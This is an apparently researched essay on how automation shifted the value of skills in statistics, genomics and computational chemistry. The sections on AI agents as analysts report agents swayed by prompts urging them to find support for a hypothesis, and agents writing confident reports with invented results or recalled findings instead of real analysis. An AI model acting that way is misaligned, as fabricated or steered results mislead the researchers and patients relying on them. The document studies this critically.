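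Nuijten and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with corrections but considered it small, because only 96 of the articles contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction. That search would miss corrections with other names. They also compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck read about two thirds of the results and found 7.2% of them inconsistent, against 4.3% in the manual check. The difference came mainly from 11 corrected p-values and 11 that the articles gave as exactly zero, which statcheck counts as an error. The rates of gross inconsistency were nearly the same, 1.0% and 0.9%, so the estimate that one in eight articles has a gross inconsistency is probably more reliable than the estimate that half have any inconsistency.

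Statistical packages calculate p-values correctly, so many of the errors probably arose when people copied, rounded or edited the numbers. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. This could reflect a bias towards publishable findings, which better checking skills alone would not fix.

It is unclear whether errors became more common as packages replaced hand calculation, as the learning-by-doing model suggests. Nuijten and colleagues found that the rate of inconsistent p-values was stable or falling between 1985 and 2013. But an earlier study they cite, by Leggett and others, found that errors in two leading journals were more common in 2005 than in 1965, before packages were common. Many other things changed over those 40 years, so the increase may have had nothing to do with software.

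### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now do the whole analysis, including the choices that statistical packages left to people. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents based on four AI models analyze three datasets, including the red-card data. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them.

Like the human teams, the agents reached different conclusions from the same data, even though Bertran and colleagues had told them exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents were also easy to steer. Across the three datasets, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt told agents to search hard for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a much smaller effect. The auditor rejected more than half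 of the runs in which agents were told to look for support, and less than a quarter of the others, but excluding the rejected runs only narrowed the gap.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of agents' analyses of the red-card data reached a yes answer, compared with 76% of the human teams' reports. The agents' answers formed two clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were more evenly spread.

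Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated a study in which 164 human teams spent the equivalent of 27 years testing hypotheses about financial markets. Their 150 AI agents tested six such hypotheses on different data in about 25 hours, for $1,558. The agents made many of the same choices as people but explored fewer options.

A few choices explained much of the disagreement. One hypothesis was about how trading volume in a large investment fund had changed over ten years, and the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that range came from whether an agent measured volume in shares or in dollars, which diverge when the price changes. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points, so adding one word to the question to specify the measure could have removed most of the disagreement.

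Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, but largely because they copied the reports, so this agreement is weak evidence of which answer is right.

### Do people catch the agents' errors?

In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, some AI agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated published findings from memory without analysing the data. The researchers thought there were too many analyses for people to review, so they used an AI auditor, but they acknowledge that how to judge such auditors is an open question. Fixed lists of choices can also miss important ones. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered fell outside their list, and one such decision changed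 a conclusion.

Gao and Xiao offer the most direct evidence about the role of human researchers. They built a system in which one agent lists the reasonable ways to analyse a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the rest and a fourth reviews the work. The human researchers set the scope, reviewed the setup and interpreted the results. The agents found the substantive errors by checking one another, before the human review.

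This shows that agents can find such errors, but not that people would have missed them, because the agents looked first. It also comes from two researchers' experience with their own system. A better test would plant known errors in agents' analyses and count how many of those errors people with different levels of training find.

The AI system takes over part of a methodologist's job. It tested ten published studies in management and economics for tens of dollars per paper. Among the analyses it judged valid, the share that supported a study's main conclusion at the usual level of significance ranged from 0% to 78%. In three studies, it judged the original researchers' main choice of analysis invalid. These figures depend on its judgments of validity, which other experts might dispute.

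### Uncertainty or lack of skill?

The disagreement between teams might not reflect differences in skill. If several analyses are equally defensible, even the best experts will disagree, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the answer is.

The red-card study suggests that differences in skill explain little of the variation in analysts' results. Teams with more professors and more statistics teaching experience found a significant effect slightly more often (78% of the time against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much as those of other teams. Specialists' ratings of how well each analysis dealt with seven possible problems had almost no correlation with its result. However, with only 29 teams, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and academic rank is a crude measure of skill. Copies of one AI model also produce different results despite having the same abilities,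 although Gao and Xiao found that much of the spread was between models.

Outright mistakes also explain some of the variation, including the reversed brain maps and the third of AI runs that failed the audit. No one knew the right answer in any of these projects, so the researchers could not score teams on how close they came. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend testing methods on simulated data, where the answer is known. The same approach could show whether skilled analysts do better.

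The objection therefore limits what these experiments can show about individuals, but they do show that the result often depends on how the analyst defines the question, as with shares and dollars, even when every calculation is correct. Faster software cannot remove this source of confusion, but a researcher can by defining the question precisely or reporting how the answer changes under different definitions.

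### How long the gains lasted and which skills changed

Statistical packages left people to choose the model, and the expert systems of the 1980s did not change that. Skill in specifying an analysis therefore stayed useful for about half a century, much longer than centaur chess players kept their advantage. Agents can now make these choices too and run hundreds of versions cheaply. In these experiments, people still largely decide what question the study should answer and whether the data can answer it.

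| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost | Packages reduced days of arithmetic to a command |
| Tool operation | Gained, but at risk | Statisticians' accounts of computing's growing role; AI agents can now write and run the code |
| Specification | Gained | Teams with the same data reached different answers because of their choices, though nobody has compared the skill's value before and after packages |
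| Checking | No evidence | Errors remained common, and statcheck automated one narrow check, but nobody has measured whether good checkers became more valuable |
| Problem choice | No evidence | The organizers of each experiment chose the question |
| New evidence | No evidence | The analysts worked with existing data, although the red-card data could not reveal the cause of the difference |

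## Evidence from costs, surveys and laboratory comparisons on genomics pipelines

Genomics is the study of an organism's complete DNA. As in statistics, researchers have given several groups the same data and compared their answers. Genomics also has cost records for its main automated step going back to 2001.

### From DNA to diagnosis

A human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion bases, the four chemical units that geneticists write as A, C, G and T. The usual machines cannot read it from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read those and use a chain of programs, a pipeline, to make sense of the results. When doctors suspect that a patient's illness has a genetic cause, the process usually has five steps:

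1. A sequencing machine reads the order of the bases in each fragment. With reads of 75 to 150 bases, laboratories aim to cover each position about 30 times, which takes roughly 600 million to 1.2 billion reads. Before Leroy Hood developed the first automated sequencer in 1986, people read the bases by eye from bands on film. According to *Why Should a Genome Be Protected?* (2026), the machine was hundreds of times faster.
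2. Alignment software finds where each read fits on a reference genome. The Human Genome Project, which produced the first reference, had to map the chromosomes before sequencing them. Correcting the draft was also very labour-intensive, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).
3. Another program lists the variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from the reference. If 16 reads show an A at some position and 14 show a G, the patient probably inherited one version from each parent. This replaces comparing sequences by eye.
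4. Annotation software looks up each variant in databases to find which gene it affects, whether it changes a protein and how common it is. A geneticist would otherwise search for this information one variant at a time.
5. A specialist interprets the remaining variants and judges which of them, if any, explains the illness. Software can shorten the list, but people still make the decision.

The middle steps became cheap early. *The cost of doing sequencing*, a 2010 post on the blog ddgenome, estimated that the computing for steps 2 to 4 cost about $145 per genome, mostly for alignment. Storage added about $1,000, and the laboratory also needed part of an analyst's and a developer's time.

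The case of Nicholas Volker, a boy with a severe intestinal disease, shows the work that remains after sequencing. According to slides by Davies, he had undergone more than 100 operations before researchers sequenced the protein-coding parts of his genome for about $75,000. They found 16,000 variants. One of them, in a gene called XIAP, led to a diagnosis and a bone marrow transplant. Interpretation is mostly checking, because even a perfectly accurate list of variants does not show which one is causing the disease.

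### The falling cost of sequencing

NHGRI has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures. The cost had fallen to about $3 million by January 2008, when the centres' data switched to newer machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and to about $750,000 by that October. It fell below $1,500 in late 2015, and the last figure in the series, for 2022, is $525, according to Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. If the cost had halved every two years since 2001, it would still have been about $74,000 in 2022.

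These figures include labour, equipment and initial data processing, but NHGRI leaves out alignment and the identification and interpretation of variants. Manufacturers' prices can leave out even more. In Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010), David Dooling of Washington University pointed out that the "$1,000 genome" covered only the chemicals and the glass cells where the reactions take place.

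Interpretation could therefore become the main expense even if its own cost stayed the same. If it cost $2,000 per patient throughout, it would have made up less than 0.1% of the combined cost of sequencing and interpretation in January 2008 and 79% at the 2022 sequencing price.

### The forecast of a $100,000 analysis

By 2010 some geneticists expected interpretation to hold the field back. At a meeting on personal genomes at Cold Spring Harbor, presenters described how fast they could sequence a patient's genome, but also how many specialists each case required, including computational biologists, pathologists, physicians and genetic counselors. Some worried that a genome sequenced for $1,000 would need a $100,000 analysis.

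This forecast was more accurate about direction than amount. ddgenome (2012), in *Congratulations on reaching the $1,000 genome*, called it "preposterous" to expect such costs in ordinary medical testing. A research project seeking new knowledge about cancer can easily spend that much on one genome, but a clinical laboratory mostly applies existing knowledge.

Even so, a diagnostics expert said in Dark Daily's *Is Illumina's $1,000 Genome a Reality?* (2014) that few patients could get a whole-genome analysis because interpretation cost so much. The alternative was to sequence only the protein-coding parts, about 1% of the genome, which also leaves far fewer variants to interpret. This is one expert's opinion in the trade press. NHGRI's series excludes interpretation, so it doesn't show how the balance between sequencing and interpretation costs changed.

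### What biologists said they lacked

Surveys offer another way to find the bottleneck. Barone, Williams and Micklos (2017), in *Unmet needs for analyzing biological big data*, asked 704 biologists with grants from the US National Science Foundation about 13 computing needs. Of these, 87% were using large datasets or expected to within three years. The most common unmet needs were all for training:

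| Need | Share who said their institution did not meet it |
|---|---|
| Training in combining different types of data | 89% |
| Training in managing data and recording how they were collected | 78% |
| Training in running analyses on large computer systems | 71% |
| High-performance computing itself | 27% |

Earlier surveys put more emphasis on equipment. In 2006, for example, IT managers at North American universities gave infrastructure and storage 46% of their funding preferences, and training and consulting 20%. The main shortage may have since shifted from equipment to skills, but the two surveys also asked different groups, IT managers in the first and biologists in the second. Only 17.7% of the biologists invited to the later survey completed it, and those who struggled with data may have been more likely to respond. Barone and her colleagues work at a centre devoted to genetics education,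 which gives them an interest in training.

In earlier surveys of people at biology conferences, 47% of respondents rated themselves beginners in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with computers, and 12% considered themselves advanced. The 176 respondents to a later survey, *Data challenges of biomedical researchers in the age of omics* (2018), rated the analysis of large-scale experimental data as their most important type of analysis. *Biology's Dry Future*, a 2013 article in *Science*, described biologists who work only with data as a growing minority but noted a lack of statistics about them.

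### Status at the bench and at the computer

The historian Stevens (2013) argues in *Life Out of Sequence* that computers became central to biology because biology changed to suit them. Before 1980 only a handful of biologists considered computers important to their work. DNA sequencing then produced long strings of letters that computers could easily store and compare, and biologists turned towards statistical questions about large datasets.

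People who were good at this work did not immediately gain status. Hartzog's (2014) review of the book describes Stevens's fieldwork at the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre in Massachusetts. The building's layout presented some work as "real science" and other work as menial, and traditional biologists tended to control the research. Stevens also suggests that Margaret Dayhoff, who compiled an early atlas of protein sequences, lost out on funding for a national database partly because others saw her work as mere collecting.

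University careers were also a problem for bioinformaticians. In *A View from the Dark Side*, a bioinformatician who joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1991 recalls that appointment committees did not know whether bioinformaticians belonged in biology or computer science. For *Hidden in the Middle* (2016), Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson surveyed 326 UK academics working in and around bioinformatics and interviewed 31 genomic scientists. Bioinformaticians often appeared in the middle of author lists, where they received little credit, or did not appear at all.

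Oversupply, which can keep earnings low for people with a bottleneck skill in the economic models, does not seem to be the explanation here. Lewis and colleagues quote leaders of the Human Genome Project, who said that demand for such specialists greatly exceeded supply. Universities organized jobs and credit by discipline, and bioinformatics did not fit the existing disciplines. Lewis and colleagues' study covers only British academics between 2004 and 2011, so it does not cover pay in companies. Attitudes may also have changed, because Bartlett, Lewis and Williams (2016), in *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics*, found differences between the field's founders and those who came later.

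### Nine laboratories and the same variants

In 2015 two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP, published a guideline for interpreting variants. It lists 28 kinds of evidence and rules for combining them to place a variant in one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a threshold that its creators called arbitrary, according to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*

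Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues tested the ACMG/AMP guideline on 99 variants in *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (2016). All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Every laboratory used both its own method and the guideline. With either method, the laboratories classifying a variant all agreed on only 34% of the variants. After discussing their differences by email and telephone, they agreed on 70 of the 99.

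The 34% figure makes the laboratories sound less reliable than they were. If three laboratories each independently had a 70% chance of choosing the best-supported class, all three would choose it only 34% of the time. Caleshu and Ashley (2016), in *Taming the genome*, note that after the discussions only 5% of the variants still had conflicting classifications likely to affect a patient's treatment. They also suspect that the laboratories may have picked difficult cases. In ClinVar, a public database of variants, laboratories disagreed on 17% of the nearly 13,000 variants that more than one of them had classified.

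Some of the disagreement came from laboratories applying the same rule differently. A variant's absence from general-population databases counts as evidence that it is harmful, but the absence means little if the database has poor data for that part of the genome. The laboratories recommended making this explicit. Caleshu and Ashley add that some laboratories knew more about particular genes and diseases. In one project, sharing unpublished data resolved 15% of the differences between laboratories in ClinVar.

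Later studies found more agreement. Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines*, reported that three laboratories agreed on 54% of 158 variants before discussion, and on 84% after reviewing most of the others. The variants were different, so the higher agreement does not prove that the laboratories had improved.

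In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker and colleagues gave more than 40 specialists the same evidence on 20 variants, along with flow diagrams to guide them, so that disagreements would reflect judgment rather than access to data. With answers grouped as harmful, uncertain or harmless, everyone who assessed a variant agreed on 14 of the 20. On a seven-level scale, full agreement fell to eight.

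Training may also help laboratories classify variants more consistently. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* (2020), 53 Chinese laboratories received the same raw data. Of the 49 whose results were reported, 42 found every variant relevant to the patients' conditions, but many misapplied the guideline's rules. After a training program, the laboratories classified a second set of cases more consistently. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the improvement may have come from easier cases.

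Clinicians still check the laboratories' work. Caleshu and Ashley report that 81% of genetic counselors who specialize in heart disease said their team reassessed classifications from testing laboratories. Their own clinic reached a different conclusion from the laboratory for 20% of 578 variants, although this does not show which was right.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Some mistakes in genomics require no expertise to find, yet thousands of papers contain them. A gene called SEPT2 provides an example:

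1. An analyst opens a list of genes in Microsoft Excel, which by default interprets "SEPT2" as a date and displays "2-Sep". It gives no warning.
2. The analyst changes the format of the column to plain numbers. Excel stores dates as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a date of 2 September 2016 becomes 42615.
3. The analyst saves the file and publishes it with a paper. Anyone who searches it for SEPT2 finds nothing.

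Sometimes nobody can recover the original name. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such files, notes that the genes MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into 1 March, so they cannot be told apart unless another column identifies them.

Researchers first described spreadsheet errors in gene names in 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, examined gene lists attached to 3,597 papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015 and confirmed errors in 704 of the papers (19.6%). In several files the errors were in the first few lines, which suggests that nobody had looked at them carefully. A simple check is to sort the column of gene names, because names the software has converted then appear at the top.

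The warning had little effect. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found errors in 30.9% of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020. This rate was higher than the earlier one partly because the study covered more journals and also looked for five-digit numbers. But the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, with no lasting decline after 2016. In June 2022, 28 of the 81 files with gene names examined in *Gene Updater* contained date errors.

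These mistakes arise when people move results between tools, so a flawless pipeline cannot prevent them. Some researchers argue that the mistakes rarely affect a paper's conclusions, though they can mislead others who reuse the files. They also don't show that biologists lacked the skill to check, since sorting a column is easy. More likely, authors and reviewers got little reward for checking supplementary files. The committee that names human genes eventually changed the names instead, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

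### What AI may leave to human interpreters

Programs have long predicted whether a variant is harmful. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms* (Ghosh, Oak and Plon, 2017) compared 25 of them on 14,819 variants from ClinVar and found that some combinations rarely agreed. The 2015 guideline counts such predictions only if all the programs a laboratory uses agree, but it does not specify which programs to use or how many. A laboratory that consults more programs is therefore less likely to be able to count their predictions.

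Newer AI models cover more kinds of variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, introduced in 2023, predicts the effect of changing one amino acid in a protein. Its AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, predicts how variants affect the activity of genes, including variants in the more than 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins. But under the guideline a prediction is only one kind of evidence, and some of the others depend on information that somebody has to collect:

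| Evidence that a variant is harmful | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It is absent from databases of the general population | A database search, which software can do |
| Programs predict that it is harmful | A model's output |
| Neither parent carries it | DNA samples from both parents |
| A laboratory test shows that it disrupts the gene's function | An experiment |
| The patient's symptoms or family history closely match the disease | An examination and an interview |

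AI agents that can write and run statistical analyses can also set up a pipeline, which is a series of programs with settings to choose. They could also automate part of interpretation by searching databases and applying the guideline's written rules, but it is less clear whether they would do this reliably. In the red-card experiments, agents' conclusions shifted when the prompt asked them to find support for a hypothesis. If agents that interpret variants behave the same way, a doctor who mentions a suspected gene could influence the classification, and someone would need to check for that.

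Interpretation has kept its value for more than a decade since sequencing became cheap. *Variant Selection and Interpretation* (2021) still describes the main challenge for diagnostic laboratories as shifting from technical quality to working out what a variant means for the patient. Applying rules consistently is probably the skill most vulnerable to automation, because each more precise version of the guideline is easier to turn into software. Judgments that depend on symptoms, family history or a new experiment should keep their value longer.

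### Ratings for genomics

| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost | Machines and software replaced reading bases by eye and much of the work of assembling and comparing sequences |
| Tool operation | Gained, but at risk | Biologists reported a shortage of training in data analysis, though universities were slow to reward the skill; AI agents can now write and run code |
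| Specification | No evidence | More precise rules may make classifications more consistent, but nobody has measured the value of being good at writing them |
| Checking | Gained | Interpreting variants became a main barrier once sequencing was cheap, and clinicians often recheck classifications; simple checks of files remained neglected |
| Problem choice | No evidence | Stevens describes a shift towards questions that suit computers, not whether choosing well paid off more |
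| New evidence | No evidence | Family samples and experiments can settle uncertain variants, but nobody has measured whether the people who produce them became more valuable |

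## Evidence from histories and experimental checks on computational chemistry

Computational chemists use computers to work out the shapes of molecules and how they react. They began to automate their calculations in the 1950s, long before geneticists had automated sequencers, so historians can trace how the field's skills changed over a longer period. Chemists can also check a calculated reaction against a measured one, whereas the statisticians and geneticists who analysed shared data could mostly compare their answers only with each other's.

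### What the programs calculate

Electrons hold the atoms of a molecule together, and the Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, describes how electrons behave. In principle, a chemist can use it to calculate the energy of any arrangement of atoms, but nobody can solve it exactly for ordinary molecules, because every electron adds three variables and repels all the other electrons. The equation for water's 10 electrons has 30 variables. Programs therefore find approximate solutions.

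To predict how fast a reaction runs, a chemist calculates the energy of the starting materials and that of the transition state, the highest point on the easiest path to the products. The difference between them is the barrier, and the rate depends on it exponentially:

k = (k_B·T/h) · e^(−ΔG/RT)

Here k is the rate constant, ΔG is the barrier, T is the temperature, and k_B, h and R are physical constants. Chemists often express barriers in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). An error of 1.4 kcal/mol is small compared with the more than 80 kcal/mol needed to break a typical bond between two carbon atoms, but at room temperature it changes the predicted rate about tenfold. The table shows what happens when a program overestimates a barrier of 20 kcal/mol in a reaction that involves a single molecule. With the true barrier, half of the material reacts within 51 seconds.

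| Error in the barrier (kcal/mol) | Predicted rate is too slow by a factor of | Predicted time for half to react |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 100 seconds |
| 1.4 | 11 | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 4,600 | 2.7 days |
| 7 | 135,000 | 80 days |

### From a year of arithmetic to 35 minutes

In *Autonomy and Automation*, the philosopher of science Lenhard traces how chemists came to calculate the properties of molecules from quantum mechanics. In the early 1930s, James and Coolidge needed more than a year of intense work to do this for the hydrogen molecule, which has only two electrons. Many chemists gave up on solving the Schrödinger equation from scratch and replaced the hardest terms with measured values, an approach they called semiempirical.

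Computers revived the original aim. In 1959 Robert Mulliken and Clemens Roothaan reported that a program could repeat in 35 minutes calculations on nitrogen that had taken a researcher and two assistants about a year. The program depended on earlier decisions about which approximations a machine could handle. In 1950, for example, Frank Boys had proposed describing electrons with mathematical functions chosen because they made the calculations easy. Other chemists were sceptical because quantum theory gave no reason to prefer these functions, but they accepted them after seeing good results.

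At first, most of a program's users were the group that had written it and a few colleagues. Chemists also gave programs away, without support, through the Quantum Chemistry Program Exchange. Gaussian, a package first released in 1970, let researchers use methods they would have struggled to program themselves. By the 1980s, companies were selling packages to drug makers, who hoped to cut the cost of finding new drugs. Small computers also let chemists run calculations in their own laboratories by then. Chemists no longer had to write code to do a calculation, but they still had to choose a method.

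### Why the user has to pick an approximation

The most popular method today is density functional theory (DFT). It uses the electron density, which describes how likely electrons are to be at each point in space, instead of following every electron. The density has only three variables, however many electrons there are. In 1964 Walter Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the density determines a molecule's lowest energy, but their proof did not give the formula that connects the two.

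A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham proposed a practical scheme that treats the electrons as if they did not interact and adds a correction for what this leaves out. Nobody knows the exact correction, so chemists use approximate formulas called functionals.

Early functionals in density functional theory (DFT) were accurate enough for physicists but not for chemists. Around 1990, researchers introduced functionals with more adjustable numbers, which they tuned until the results matched known cases. Within a few years, chemistry papers using DFT rose from about 30 a year to more than 4,000. In a talk abstract, *Recipes For Any Occasion*, Lenhard ties this success to cheap small computers, which let researchers try a version, compare it with data and try again.

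Because tuning shaped these functionals, chemists can't tell from theory alone which one suits a new molecule. Gaussian offers more than a dozen, and its makers advise users to try several. Lenhard argues that tuning improved predictions but weakened explanations, because it is hard to tell which part of the model produced a good result. The software runs smoothly whichever functional the user picks, just as statistical software does whichever control variables a statistician chooses.

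### Arguments about black boxes

Hocquet and Wieber (2017), in *Only the Initiates Will Have the Secrets Revealed*, studied what chemists thought of this change. They analysed two heated exchanges on the Computational Chemistry List, an email forum founded in 1991 that brought together students, professors, programmers and software sellers.

The first mailing-list dispute began in June 1993, when a chemist who also headed a software company announced results from a new semiempirical method and promised a full description later. An employee of another software company objected that nobody could reproduce the results. Other subscribers then described their own difficulties, which Wieber and Hocquet recount in *Computational Chemistry as "Voodoo Quantum Mechanics"*. Mark Thompson had tried to rebuild an older method from its publications and found misprints, inconsistent units and unexplained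 numbers taken from other methods. A researcher in Paris had come across calculations on sulfur compounds made with a program that officially had no sulfur values for the method used. The values turned out to come from a different method, and nobody had tested the combination.

Publishing the code would have helped only so much. One undergraduate asked who would want to read through 350,000 lines of someone else's program.

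The second exchange, in 2001, started with a dispute over Gaussian's licence, which prevented a doctoral student from sharing instructions for compiling the program on new hardware. Phil Hultin, an organic chemist who mainly did experiments, then asked for a better manual and an easier interface. Some specialists opposed this because they feared users would treat the program as a black box, and experimenters on the list had to defend themselves against the charge that they merely pushed buttons. Hocquet and Wieber point out that the specialists had mixed interests, because careless users could discredit a field that other chemists did not yet fully trust, but more users would bring it recognition.

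The argument was still going on when Jarowski (2015) told the same list that industry wanted fast predictions, and that "level nerds", people preoccupied with the level of theory, stood in the way of cooperation with experimenters. The posts are the opinions of people who chose to write, and they do not show whether non-specialists got worse results. The best evidence on accuracy concerns calculations by specialists.

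### One reaction, measured step by step

That evidence comes from *A Case Study of the Mechanism of Alcohol-Mediated Morita Baylis−Hillman Reactions* (Plata and Singleton, 2015). The reaction joins two small organic molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond. A catalyst attaches to the first molecule, and the pair then joins the second. One carbon atom must then lose a proton (a hydrogen nucleus) before the catalyst can come off. The solvent, methanol, speeds up the reaction.

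Chemists had proposed two ways the proton could move. In a proton shuttle, an alcohol molecule sits between the carbon and a nearby oxygen atom and passes the proton across in one step. In ordinary acid–base chemistry, the solvent first gives a proton to the oxygen, and a methoxide ion (methanol that has lost a proton) then takes one from the carbon. Eleven papers had reported calculations of the reaction's mechanism, and all seven that addressed how the proton moves favoured the shuttle.

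Plata and Singleton tested this in the laboratory in several ways:

- They measured the reaction's speed at temperatures from −21°C to 64°C. It peaked near room temperature instead of rising steadily, which suggested that two steps of similar difficulty controlled it.
- They used methanol with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of its exchangeable hydrogen. The initial speed hardly changed, so the slowest step probably did not move a proton from the solvent. Deuterium on the carbon that loses its proton slowed the reaction about threefold, so that step did matter.
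- They compared how fast molecules with ordinary carbon and with the heavier carbon-13 reacted. The small differences fitted a reaction in which removing the proton was about four times slower than forming the carbon–carbon bond.
- They made a close relative of a short-lived intermediate, then a second version with a methyl group on the oxygen, which could not take part in a shuttle. Both lost the proton at nearly the same speed.

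The last experiment is the most direct, because blocking the oxygen should have slowed the reaction sharply if it had depended on the shuttle. The other measurements also support one another. Three independent methods gave differences of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 kcal/mol between the two main barriers.

### How the calculations failed

Plata and Singleton then calculated the reaction with two of the most popular functionals and several common corrections. The predicted energy of one transition state varied by 48 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of 10^35 in the rate. Every method was wrong by more than 7 kcal/mol for at least one energy, and none was the most accurate for more than one measured energy.

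The errors also favoured the wrong mechanism, the shuttle. Common solvent models treat the liquid as a uniform medium, so they miss how individual solvent molecules surround and stabilize a charged particle. This made the separate charged particles in the acid–base route look far too unstable. Earlier researchers therefore had little chance of finding that route, while the shuttle was easy to calculate. Seven studies agreed partly because they shared this weakness, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

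Some researchers also overlooked conflicts with what they already knew. One team calculated a barrier of 63.2 kcal/mol and described its results as "in good agreement" with earlier experiments, although a reaction with that barrier would run about 10^30 times more slowly than the real one. In another paper, researchers corrected a severe mathematical error but kept their conclusion, because they also changed how they estimated entropy.

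Easy checks would have caught some of these errors. A chemist can estimate the overall barrier from how long the reaction takes, and that estimate alone would have ruled out two of the combinations Plata and Singleton tested. Requiring the method to predict that the reaction works at all would have led to the combination with the best overall results. But even that combination identified the wrong step as the slowest, and only the detailed experiments revealed the mistake.

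Seeman and Tantillo (2022), in *Understanding chemistry*, see calculation as a remedy for a different kind of flexibility, that of the rules of thumb chemists have long relied on, which can be made to fit almost any result. Tantillo jokes with students that any good organic chemist has at least two competing explanations ready and, once the result is in, declares that one of them must be right. Good quantum chemistry, by contrast, could have predicted the result. Plata and Singleton's findings weaken that contrast, because a researcher who can choose among many defensible methods has a similar freedom. Calculation removes this freedom only if the researcher settles on a method before knowing the answer.

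Plata and Singleton still found calculations useful for interpreting the carbon-13 measurements and for estimating distances between atoms in the transition state. They also warned against generalizing from one case. Their reaction involves charged intermediates and brings together several molecules in solution, so it is much harder to calculate than, for example, the rearrangement of a single molecule without charges.

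*The Dangers of Blind DFT Predictions* (2022) describes a similar failure in a calculated mechanism for a reaction between a carbon–carbon and a carbon–oxygen double bond. The calculation suggested that both new bonds formed in one step, in which case the least crowded starting materials should have reacted best. They did not react, while others that could better stabilize a charge did. The solvent model was again at fault. A chemist could doubt the mechanism without a new experiment by comparing it with the list of materials that worked.

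### Better methods and what they leave out

Winter (2015), in *Making a bad calculation*, accepted Plata and Singleton's criticism but thought it more realistic to take precautions than to give up calculating such reactions. Jeremy Harvey, Raghavan Sunoj and their co-authors replied more directly in *Mechanism and reactivity in the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction*. Harvey and Sunoj had worked on some of the earlier calculations, and the group agreed that those had failed to reproduce known features of the reaction. But they argued that Plata and Singleton had overstated the problem, because the best current methods agreed with experiment within the expected error of 1 to 5 kcal/mol.

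That is a large improvement, but an error of 5 kcal/mol still changes a rate by a factor of several thousand. The new calculations were also done after the measurements, so they show that careful specialists can reproduce a known answer, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

Calculations have also guided experiments. Slides from Imperial College London's *The Houk-List Model* describe a 2003 calculation that gave a clear prediction, which chemists then tested in the laboratory. The approach became very influential, but the slides include a caution that the calculation's estimated error of 0.4 kcal/mol may be unrealistically small.

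More recently, Laczkó, Pápai and Nagy wrote in *Understanding DFT uncertainties for more reliable reactivity predictions* that chemists now expect DFT to be reliable for reactions of common elements if they avoid certain known difficulties. But in three ordinary organic reactions, good modern functionals still disagreed by 8 to 13 kcal/mol. The usual advice to try several functionals until they agree does not help in such cases.

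Laczkó and colleagues checked DFT results against coupled cluster, a more accurate method that usually comes within about 1 kcal/mol of the right electronic energy. It takes about ten times as much computation as a typical DFT calculation, but even the largest structure in the study took only about half a day on 16 processor cores. Chemists can therefore now use one program to check another, so they need less personal experience to know which functional to trust.

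This check covers only part of the problem. When Plata and Singleton applied corrections from similarly accurate calculations to the charged intermediate, the result was still wrong by more than 20 orders of magnitude, because the error lay in the solvent model. They called this "false reassurance". Reviews cited by Laczkó and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is shifting from modelling the electrons to modelling the effects of temperature and surroundings and the many paths a reaction might take. As the models of bottlenecks predict, improving one step has made the others more important.

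### Who builds and maintains the programs

Chemists who no longer write their own code depend on others to write it. In *A perspective on the future of quantum chemical software*, Neese (2024) considers how long this arrangement can last. He has a stake in the answer because he leads the development of ORCA, a package with nearly 70,000 registered users that is free for academics and sold to industry by a company.

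Neese's evidence for the value of building tools comes from his own program, ORCA. He ran versions dating from 2005 to 2023 on the same modern computer, using a 176-atom antibiotic as the test. Better algorithms had made the calculation about 20 times faster at a basic level of detail and nearly 200 times faster at a higher one. He estimates that faster processors made it only seven times faster. This is one molecule and one package, but it suggests that a few skilled programmers saved many users a great deal of time.

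Universities reward this work poorly. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on short contracts write most of the code, and they need to publish quickly. Neese writes that someone who spends years on an excellent software library may get one paper out of it, while someone who uses it for a few weeks on a fashionable problem may get far more credit. Several successful packages have already disappeared after their founders left, because few young researchers want to build a career on another person's project. Bioinformaticians had a similar problem, as many people depended on their skills but their work went largely unrecognized in author lists.

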